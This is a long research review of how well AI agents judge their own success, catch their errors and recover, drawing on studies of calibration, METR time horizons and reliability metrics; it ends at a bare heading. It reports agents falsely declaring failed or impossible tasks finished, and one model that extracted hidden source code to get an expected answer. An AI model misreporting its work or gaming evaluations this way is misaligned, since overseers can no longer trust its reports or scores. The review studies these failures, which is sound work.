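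A fresh copy did the judging, so an agent's attachment to its own earlier decisions can't explain the overconfidence, but a preference for its own style of code might. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had two of the models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also passed more often in the full set of tasks, so its higher scores for its own work may partly reflect quality rather than favouritism.

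The fresh copy also couldn't run the code. An agent that had watched its own tests fail might have been less confident.

### Confidence during the run

The copies' confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of that in failed runs throughout. The copies were becoming more doubtful about unfinished work in general, so the decline did little to identify the runs that were going wrong.

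Kaddour and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.5 a partial exception because its drop in confidence was weakly related to the outcome. But its confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Three-quarters of the way through, its AUROC was 0.52, so a supervisor who stopped the runs with the lowest confidence would have been choosing almost at random.

Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC instead rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the later checkpoints. The model had only 22 successes, so the rise could also be due to chance.

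Claude's average estimate of its success fell from 37% to 17% during its runs, then rose to 61% once the patch was finished. The estimate matched the true success rate at some point in the second half of the runs, but only by coincidence as it fell. The later rise doesn't necessarily show that Claude regained confidence, because the questions differed. During the run, the prompt asked the copy to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, and afterwards it asked whether a particular patch was correct. A cleaner test would use the same wording at every checkpoint.

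### Asking for bugs

Telling the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate produced the best calibration of any method for all three models, although they remained overconfident by 20 to 40 percentage points. Without that instruction, the copies rated 72% of the failed attempts at least 70% likely to have succeeded, compared with 45% when they were given it.

In one task, the agent had to make a new identifier appear in search results on the website Open Library, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems traced the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it a 25% chance.

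That example may not be typical. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally on working and faulty code, and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. It rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but neither increase was statistically significant. The extra scrutiny also took nearly twice as many steps and raised the cost per task from 23 cents to 52, so it is worth the money only if it changes which attempts get low confidence estimates.

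### Claims that a task is finished

People who use agents seldom ask for a probability. They usually rely on a report of completion from the agent that did the work, not from a copy of that agent.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 pairs of tasks on seven self-hosted websites. In each pair, the agent did the task once on the normal site and once with a complication added, such as a decoy record, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could still complete every task. The researchers checked the site's stored data to see whether the required changes had happened, whatever the agent reported.

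The table covers the six agents that read pages as text, on the disrupted sites. The second column follows from the published pass rates.

| Agent | Runs that failed | Runs declared finished | Declared runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 99–100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 99–100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 99–100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85% | 99–100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | about 65% | 55% |
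| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | about 65% | 58% |

For the Gemini and GPT agents, the second and fourth columns are almost identical. These agents declared practically everything finished, so their declarations gave users no information beyond how often the agents fail.

The Claude agents were more likely to have passed a run when they declared it finished. By the published percentages, they passed a bit under half of those runs and fewer than one in ten of the rest. But agents that didn't declare a run finished hadn't necessarily recognized that they had failed. Across all the agents, many of these runs ended with the agent repeating an action or running out of steps.

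An agent that declares a run finished isn't always claiming success, since it could be explaining that it got stuck. Yin and colleagues searched each agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved" and "submitted", and found them in 77% of the cases where an agent had declared a run finished with a required change missing. This suggests that most were real claims of success, although a keyword search would also match "could not be saved".

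These rates come from sites designed to mislead. In about a sixth of the disrupted runs, the site reported success but changed nothing, much like the airline booking system that He and colleagues used. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and stopped at step 5 without checking the order. On the normal sites it passed 72% of its tasks, so if it also declared every task finished, about 28% of its declarations there would still have been false, compared with 54% on the misleading sites.

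Yin and colleagues point out that more steps probably wouldn't help these agents much, because the agents stopped on their own. They would have done better to reread the site before declaring the task finished.

### An agent that never admitted failure

Desktop tasks show a similar pattern without planted complications. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The agent solved 290 of them. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

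Some of the 64 claims were less wrong than others, because the researchers counted anything short of a full score as a failure and 13 of the tasks had earned partial credit. Still, in 61 of the claims, the agents mentioned no obstacles.

The agent often wrote about its difficulties while it worked. In one run it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", then reported the task as done. Phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Their frequency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76, far better than the agent's final claim did. This isn't necessarily evidence that the agent recognized it was failing, since the amount of text it wrote predicted failure slightly better, at 0.80. But a detection rate based on final reports would miss much of what the agent wrote about its difficulties.

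Claims also became less reliable in longer runs. A claim made within ten steps was right 88% of the time, and one made after fifty steps was right 41% of the time. This makes the claims less useful to people delegating long tasks, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent's judgement got worse. The agent claimed success almost regardless of what had happened, so the accuracy of its claims followed its success rate, which is lower on longer tasks.

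Kumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. It solved 113 tasks and falsely claimed success 118 times, but it also declared failure 142 times. They conclude that greater capability made agents better at the tasks but no longer inclined to report problems.

Comparing two agents that differ in model, size and software can't establish that, and the counts suggest a more ordinary explanation. UI-TARS claimed success in 214 of its 361 runs and reached its limit of 100 steps in 147, the same as the number of runs in which it didn't claim success. Unless it often claimed success on its last step, nearly all of its 142 declarations of failure came from runs that had used up their steps. Declaring failure with no steps left is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than stopping early to report a problem, and the agent's software may even have recorded the failure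 automatically.

The stronger agent also had fewer occasions to admit failure, because the same Qwen model first checked whether each task was possible. When asked this directly, the model correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. The agent attempted the other seven impossible tasks and falsely claimed success on all of them.

When no test exists, a false claim is harder to catch. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Five failings recurred, including poor judgement about what counts as publishable research and failure to back out of dead ends. With only two case studies and no confidence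 ratings, this is weak evidence about calibration, but it suggests that an agent can complete every technical step and still misjudge whether the result is any good.

### Whether post-training damages calibration

One explanation for the overconfidence is how developers train models. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent, largely by rewarding responses that people prefer or correct answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that base models are often well calibrated and that post-training spoils this, so developers just need to preserve the calibration that is already there.

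A simple case shows the mechanism they describe. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", and a confident wrong answer scores the same as a hesitant one. A model trained this way is not rewarded for expressing doubt. Nor is an agent rewarded for expressing doubt in its final report if its reward depends only on whether the task succeeds.

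Hu and colleagues say that developers have also made the problem harder to see, because no major release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves.

But their argument relies on earlier studies, mostly of single answers, so applying it to agents is a large extrapolation. A base model gives well-calibrated probabilities for the next piece of text, but forecasting whether fifty steps of work will pass a set of tests is a different task, and it's possible that no model has ever been good at it. To test the argument directly, researchers could save copies of one model at several stages of post-training and ask each copy to judge the same finished runs. If the later copies were more overconfident, post-training would be the likely cause.

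### Training agents to predict their own success

If rewards make agents overconfident, different rewards might fix it. In a fairly careful set of experiments, Hathidara rewarded a small agent for accurate confidence as well as for finishing household tasks. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning to report low confidence.

Training also made the agent's high confidence a somewhat better predictor of success. Before training, 49% of the agent's most confident early steps (the top tenth) came from runs that went on to succeed. After training, the figure was between 56% and 66%, depending on the version of the reward. The overall success rate was 20%. A control agent, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for stating it accurately, didn't improve.

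This gain came from distinguishing between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. At the first step, before the environment had given any feedback, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. For attempts at the same task, the trained agents' AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.66 over the first three steps, compared with 0.61 before training, and no version met the success standard Hathidara had set in advance.

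The training method, which compares six attempts by the agent at the same task, may be partly responsible. When all six fail, the comparison doesn't show what a bad attempt looks like, and the update only lowers the agent's confidence in that task. An agent trained this way would probably learn which tasks are hopeless before it learned anything about its own errors.

In TextWorld, training did help the agent distinguish early on between attempts that would succeed and those that would fail, raising the AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps. The agent's success rate also rose, from 15% to 26%, so it may have learned as much about the games as about its own abilities.

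Even the gain between tasks did not make the household agent's early confidence more useful for choosing tasks. If someone had used it to pick the more promising half, 36% of the attempts at those tasks would have succeeded before training and 35% to 36% after.

A separate statistical model can calibrate the agent's confidence instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple one on 48 measurements of how the agent's token probabilities changed over a run, such as how sharply they moved between steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656, and the statistical model reduced this to 0.031. Discrimination improved only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.614 to 0.644. It improved more on two easier question sets, from 0.655 to 0.752 and from 0.593 to 0.706.

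So a run contains some signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the tasks were mostly question answering, and the program needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Whether better self-knowledge would prevent failures

These findings matter for long tasks only if agents with better self-knowledge fail less, and Wang's MIRROR benchmark is the main evidence against that. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. The models then attempted 597 short tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. Wang counted a "confident failure" when a model attempted a part in one of its weak areas without using a tool or asking for help, and got it wrong.

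Wang's measure of miscalibration didn't predict confident failures after controlling for accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.04), but accuracy itself did (a correlation of −0.39). This suggests that choosing a more accurate model would do more to reduce failures than choosing a better-calibrated one. Similarly, in ReInBench, the gap between an older Claude model and a newer one came somewhat more from making fewer errors than from recovering from them.

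Telling the models about their own weaknesses made no difference either. They failed confidently in 60.0% of cases with no information and in 60.5% when Wang gave them their own scores. Adding an instruction to act on the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when software made the decision instead of the models and handed work in weak areas to someone else.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because work that a model hands over can't count as its own confident failure, even if the helper then gets it wrong. With helpers who were right about half the time, the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 37% to 48%.

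The null result has a weakness too. Wang's measure is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. In a check on three models, the answer format alone explained roughly a quarter of that difference. If the measure captures self-knowledge poorly, its failure to predict anything is weak evidence about self-knowledge. Accuracy was bound to be somewhat related to confident failure, because a wrong answer is part of the definition of confident failure.

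Another comparison in the same work is harder to dismiss. In one setting without tools, the models failed in 70% of cases in their weak areas when they handed nothing over. Handing over the 49% of work in which they were least confident reduced this to 31%. Handing over the same amount at random should reduce it to about 36%, so using their confidence to choose lowered the failure rate by only about five percentage points more than choosing at random.

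MIRROR's tasks were short, and most of the models it tested were older open ones. A model had little chance to make an error, see its effects and go back, so the benchmark measures whether models know what they are bad at, not whether they notice when something has gone wrong. An agent could be poor at one of these and good at the other.

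## Comparing people and agents

The figures for people and agents come from different studies and cover the same kind of error in only a few cases. The table shows the closest matches side by side.

| Kind of error | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and other execution errors | 83–87% noticed in statistics problems, 84–95% in database problems | No comparable rate |
| Wrong method or plan | 48–52% noticed in statistics problems, 68–82% in database problems | 0% recovered from without a hint, in computer tasks |
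| Skipped steps | 0% noticed in statistics problems | No comparable rate |
| Fault in a tool | No comparable rate | 91% noticed with an error message, 59% without |
| All kinds | 45–86% noticed in laboratory problems, 18–55% dealt with by airline crews | 39–88% noticed and 52% recovered from in ReInBench |

The bottom row could support almost any conclusion about how agents compare with people. Agents look worse than people solving database problems, but about as good as airline crews or better.

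### Why the rows don't match

The studies counted errors differently. The psychologists who had people think aloud included errors that people fixed within seconds. In ReInBench, an error is an incorrect state of the system, so an agent that has a wrong idea and drops it before acting hasn't made one. Suppose a person makes 20 slips and catches 17, and makes five wrong plans and catches two, for a detection rate of 76%. If 15 of the slips were caught before they changed anything, ReInBench would leave those out, and the same person's rate would be 40%, or four errors out of ten.

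Errors also differ in size. A slip in a statistics problem may be one wrong digit, while a single step by an agent can write a whole file. Error rates are also hard to compare. In a review of its own statistical methods, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that 3% of agents' steps in software work were wrong when the previous step was right. The figure for people covers only errors they never corrected, while the figure for agents includes wrong steps they may still correct, so the two don't show that agents err three to six times as often.

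Feedback probably matters more than either. The nurses who noticed none of their errors got no feedback about them in their routine, whereas coding agents can see tests fail. Time matters too. People in the laboratory worked at their own pace, but pilots couldn't pause the flight and some agents reached a step limit. Pilots also had help from controllers and each other, while most of the agents worked alone.

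### A matched experiment

In a fair comparison, people and agents would get the same tasks, tools and planted faults, and the same annotators would read both sets of records. METR already does part of this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people whose completion times METR measures generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

Suppose each task, such as finding out why a program reports the wrong totals, takes a skilled person about an hour. Every task has a normal version and a version with one fault, which might be a data file with its dates shifted by a day or a tool that stops with an error message. An agent can attempt both versions many times, because nothing carries over between runs. A person would remember the first attempt, so each person should get only one version of a task. Researchers should assign the tasks at random,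 since people who choose their own will probably choose what they are good at. Researchers should also keep the records of anyone who gives up.

Planted tool faults don't test how well people catch their own errors, and researchers can't plant a mistake in a person's memory the way Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history. As a partial substitute, researchers can give people and agents the same half-finished work containing a mistake and say that a colleague started it. To study errors that people and agents make themselves, researchers would have to rely on annotation.

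The annotators shouldn't know whether a record came from a person or an agent. Software could log each action and its result in one format, leaving out the timing because it would reveal which records came from agents. An error would count only if it changed a file or some other part of the system. This rule excludes typos that a person corrects instantly and ideas that an agent discards. In a second pass, annotators could add what people said aloud and what agents wrote while reasoning. Some of the people should work in silence, because talking can change how well they do.

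A one-hour time limit would hurt people more than agents, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. It seems better to let both work until they declare the task finished, and to count uncorrected errors at several points during the work. People and agents would work alone at first, and a later round could give each one a reviewer to measure the value of help separately.

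If people noticed 80% of the faults and agents 60%, the experiment would need about 80 faulty attempts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding an equal number of fault-free attempts to measure false alarms would bring the human work to roughly 160 skilled hours. The experiment would actually need more, because several attempts by one person aren't independent. This would be expensive but not unreasonable, and METR has already paid for a good deal of human work. Its existing data come closest to a matched comparison, but they record only whether each attempt succeeded, not what went wrong during it.

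### METR's task horizons

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or an estimate if there are no reliable times. METR then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so β was about 1.

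The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. The people are new to the task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project might finish sooner.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

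Later results are less definite because the tests are no longer hard enough for the newest agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". There are also few human timings for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January version.

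### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The shape of the success curve has attracted as much interest as the horizon, because it might show how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. The horizon T is then a half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

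Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks completes a quarter of the two-hour ones. By the same rule, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also warned that the curve combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

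In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard rate may change over time. It adds a shape parameter, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows what those values mean for people and agents with the same 50% horizon.

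| Shape k | Success at a tenth of the horizon | At twice the horizon | At ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |

On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, people would succeed about three times as often as an agent with a k of 0.6, and 200 times as often as an agent with a constant hazard. On short tasks the order reverses, and people do worst.

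The refit changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, as he notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. k had also barely changed as models improved. Progress had come from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a uniform reduction lengthens the horizons at every success rate by the same factor.

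Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, its k was similar to that of other agents, while its other parameter had reached the human level. Hamilton took the remaining gap in k between people and agents as a sign that people are better at correcting errors.

This reading has a problem even before we look at the data, because better correction doesn't by itself make the hazard fall during a task. In the simple formula for error catching, repairing more errors lowers the residual error rate equally on every step, so the hazard is lower but still constant. In the three-state model from Wang and colleagues, the hazard starts at zero because no run is contaminated yet, then rises and levels off at about 3% per step without recovery and 0.5% with it. In both models, recovery makes the hazard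 much lower but doesn't give a k below 1.

Correction would produce a falling hazard only if people got better at it as they worked, perhaps because they come to understand the program. That is plausible, but it is a more specific claim than that people correct errors better than agents do. Ord's earlier inference is also shaky for this reason. He took the constant hazard as a hint that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, but an agent that recovered from most of its mistakes at a steady rate would also have a constant hazard.

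### A mix of easy and hard tasks

The hazard can also appear to fall when nobody corrects any errors. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. After two hours, 82% of attempts at easy tasks are still on course, compared with 14% of attempts at hard tasks. Because most of the surviving attempts are now at easy tasks, the average hazard among all surviving attempts has dropped to about 0.23 per hour.

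In this example, the success rate is 50% at 1.8 hours and 8% at 18 hours. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 that Ord gives as typical of agents.

Pooling people lowers k further. Each agent has its own curve, but METR's human curve combines many people. If half of them failed at three times the rates in the example and half at a third of those rates, the group would succeed 50% of the time at two hours and 13% at 20 hours, which corresponds to a k of about 0.47. The gap between people and agents could therefore be partly or wholly due to pooling, as Ord warned in 2025. He added in a footnote that differences between tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

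Tasks that take people similar amounts of time differ a lot in difficulty for agents. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of the tasks.

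*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who studied command-line agents) shows that if tasks differ in difficulty by a fixed multiplier on their hazard, the k fitted to a success curve is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. The within-task k could be 0.37 or anything higher for people, and 0.6 or anything higher for an agent with a fitted k of 0.6. Both could therefore have a constant hazard within every task, or a rising one. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a perfectly measured curve has this limitation.

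Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant within tasks, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the success rate as much as doubling the task's length. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two attempts at a two-hour task both succeed is 34%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a four-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, requiring a second success lowers the success rate by less than doubling the length would, and if the hazard falls, by more.

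By this test, agents' hazard may rise during a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, while a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the smaller ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. An anonymous analysis that Zhao also cites used another method to account for differences between tasks, and it also found values above 1. If these analyses are right, agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, and the falling hazard came from mixing tasks.

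These results hold only if the attempts are independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of that size. Zhao tested the last condition in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task where software could check each step. When the models had to do twice as many steps, they did worse even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest share of this drop. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to one model but lowered the other's accuracy on the shared steps. So the condition can fail, although nobody knows by how much it fails on METR's tasks.

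The same correction is harder to make for people, because nobody can attempt a task twice as if it were new. Comparing different people on one task would reveal differences between tasks, but it wouldn't remove the differences between people, which are the main reason to distrust the human curve.

### Task length, human data and the choice of curve

Even a sound estimate of k would be hard to interpret, because long tasks may also need more knowledge or better judgement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Lengthening a task from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than lengthening it from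 30 minutes to five hours. On a success curve, the flat stretch would look like a period when agents rarely fail, even if it reflects only which tasks METR included.

The task lengths are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When no times are available and someone estimates the length instead, the factor is about four. Errors this large put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa, which flattens the curve and lowers k.

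The human data are also selected in ways that could make people look better on long tasks than they are. METR's times come from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. He also suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but he couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, human success would fall more slowly with task length than any one person's would, and the fitted k would be too low. People could also fail by giving up or running out of time, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily contain a missed error.

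The Weibull curve is also not clearly the right one. METR tested how well various curves predicted an agent's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent predicted best. This suggests that the differences in shape between agents are mostly noise, which is a reason not to read much into whether an agent's k is 0.6 or 0.9. Ord says the logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. The choice matters a great deal when work must be reliable, because the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate.

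A few failures on very easy tasks can also change a curve's shape. METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted its logistic curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on short tasks had made the original curve flatter.

The human Weibull curve may have been flattened in a similar way. With 50% success at 1.5 hours and a k of 0.37, skilled professionals would fail about 12% of one-minute tasks. That seems too high compared with the 0.5% to 1% that METR mentions for trivial tasks, although one-minute tasks aren't always trivial. If the curve is wrong for the first minute, we have little reason to trust what it implies about how people's hazard changes over the following hours.

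Scoring attempts partway through would be more informative than refitting the curves. Zhao recommends a fixed checkpoint, on tasks with comparable openings, to test whether early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. METR could use the same checkpoint to measure correction directly. If it saved the state of each human and agent attempt halfway through a long task, it could count the attempts that contained an error at that point and check how many of those errors were gone at the end.

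## Whether reliability evaluations should report recovery separately

Most published evaluations of agents report a success rate, and some now add measures of how consistent and predictable the agents are. Very few report a recovery rate, which is how often agents correct their own errors. The case for reporting it depends on what it would add to the success rate and whether researchers can measure it well enough to justify the work.

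### What evaluations report now

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has one of the broadest sets of measures. It covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, tested on 165 GAIA questions and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times.

Their twelve measures fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and cost similar amounts. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Safety covers how often agents break rules and how serious the consequences are.

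Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. We can learn little about recovery from these scores, because each agent rated its confidence only once, after finishing. An agent that made an error and fixed it should end up as confident as one that never made the error.

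The test of tool faults comes closer to measuring recovery, and most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But about 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, which are all obvious, and none replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one. The test was also milder than its fault rate of 20% of tool calls suggests. Rabanser and colleagues describe the agent as retrying the failed calls, but in their pseudocode the testing software retries them. Those retries would remove about 90% of the faults before the agent saw them, so the agent would see only about 2% of calls fail.

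None of the twelve measures isolates recovery from an agent's own errors. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out repair time, which they regard as a property of the infrastructure that runs the model. That makes sense for a server outage, but not for an agent that spends 40 steps repairing a file it damaged. They already collect some of the relevant information by instructing the AI judge that rates error severity to note when an agent recovered, but they don't turn those notes into a score.

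In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success declines with task length. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 attempts in total. With standard agent software, the models completed an average of 76.3% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% of those that take two hours or more. They also measured how much results vary, how much of a task agents complete when they fail, and when an agent's tool use becomes disorganised. The last measure shows when a run starts to go wrong, but not whether the agent recovers.

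Khanal and colleagues also take a faster-than-expected decline in success on longer tasks as a sign that agents persist in their errors. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on those longer tasks. Longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the decline is a poor substitute for counting recoveries.

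Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep the same four groups and add governability and recoverability. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time. Recoverability is whether someone or something can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. They suggest measuring recoverability by the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and the success rate of rollbacks, but they give no results for agents. Their definition covers the whole system, so a monitor that stops a bad run counts as much as an agent that notices its own error.

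### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose agent A makes an error on 1% of its steps and never recovers, while agent B makes an error on 5% of its steps and recovers from 80% of them. Both average one uncorrected error per 100 steps. By the simple compounding formula, both finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Testing them on longer or shorter tasks wouldn't distinguish them either, because their success rates are the same at every length.

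Now suppose both agents move to a workplace with no automatic tests and few error messages, where B's recovery rate halves to 40%. B now leaves three uncorrected errors per 100 steps, and its success rate falls to about 5%. A never recovered from errors, so its success rate stays at 37%. If better feedback instead raised B's recovery rate to 90%, B would finish about 61% of the tasks.

B may also do more harm during a run, because it makes five times as many errors. If one error in ten results in a wrong message to a customer before the agent can catch it, B sends about one wrong message every two runs and A sends one every ten.

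Some evidence suggests that real agents with similar results differ in how they recover. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced GraceBench, which tests agents on 169 tasks in ten phone apps. They mapped each app's screens, then recorded when an agent left the routes that lead to the goal and whether it came back. They compared pairs of models that had the same result and equal progress on the same task. Among the comparable pairs in which both models succeeded, 53% had recovery scores that differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

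That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the score depends on both whether the agent returned and how quickly. In a run with only one detour, taking two steps to return instead of one halves the score. The stronger evidence is that when Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks in half, the models' rankings by share of detours recovered were similar in both halves, with a correlation of about 0.8. The change in rankings in Recovery-Bench also suggests that recovery is partly separate from ordinary success.

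Evaluators could instead test agents in the conditions where they will be used. Running B without tests or error messages would make its weakness obvious. This approach is often better when those conditions are known and easy to reproduce. A recovery rate is more useful when the conditions are unknown or hard to reproduce, or when one published evaluation has to serve people who will use the agent in many different settings.

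### Whether success already includes recovery

One objection is that a separate measure is redundant, because an uncorrected error that matters should already make the task fail.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a similar objection, that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from always right. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability, since one may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably.

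Agents can pass a test without fixing their errors. *SecondChance* saved 129 errors that agents had made in their own runs and had other models take over right after each one. In one set of tasks, involving personal apps, the models passed the original test 84 times. In 40 of those cases the error was still there, sometimes a duplicate payment.

Better tests would catch some of these errors. A test for unexpected payments, for example, would have failed the runs with duplicates. But whoever writes the test has to anticipate every kind of damage an agent might do, whereas someone measuring recovery starts from an error that has already happened and checks whether its effects are gone. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a final score can't show whether an agent threw away valid work or resumed from a version someone had already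 rejected.

### The cost of counting recoveries

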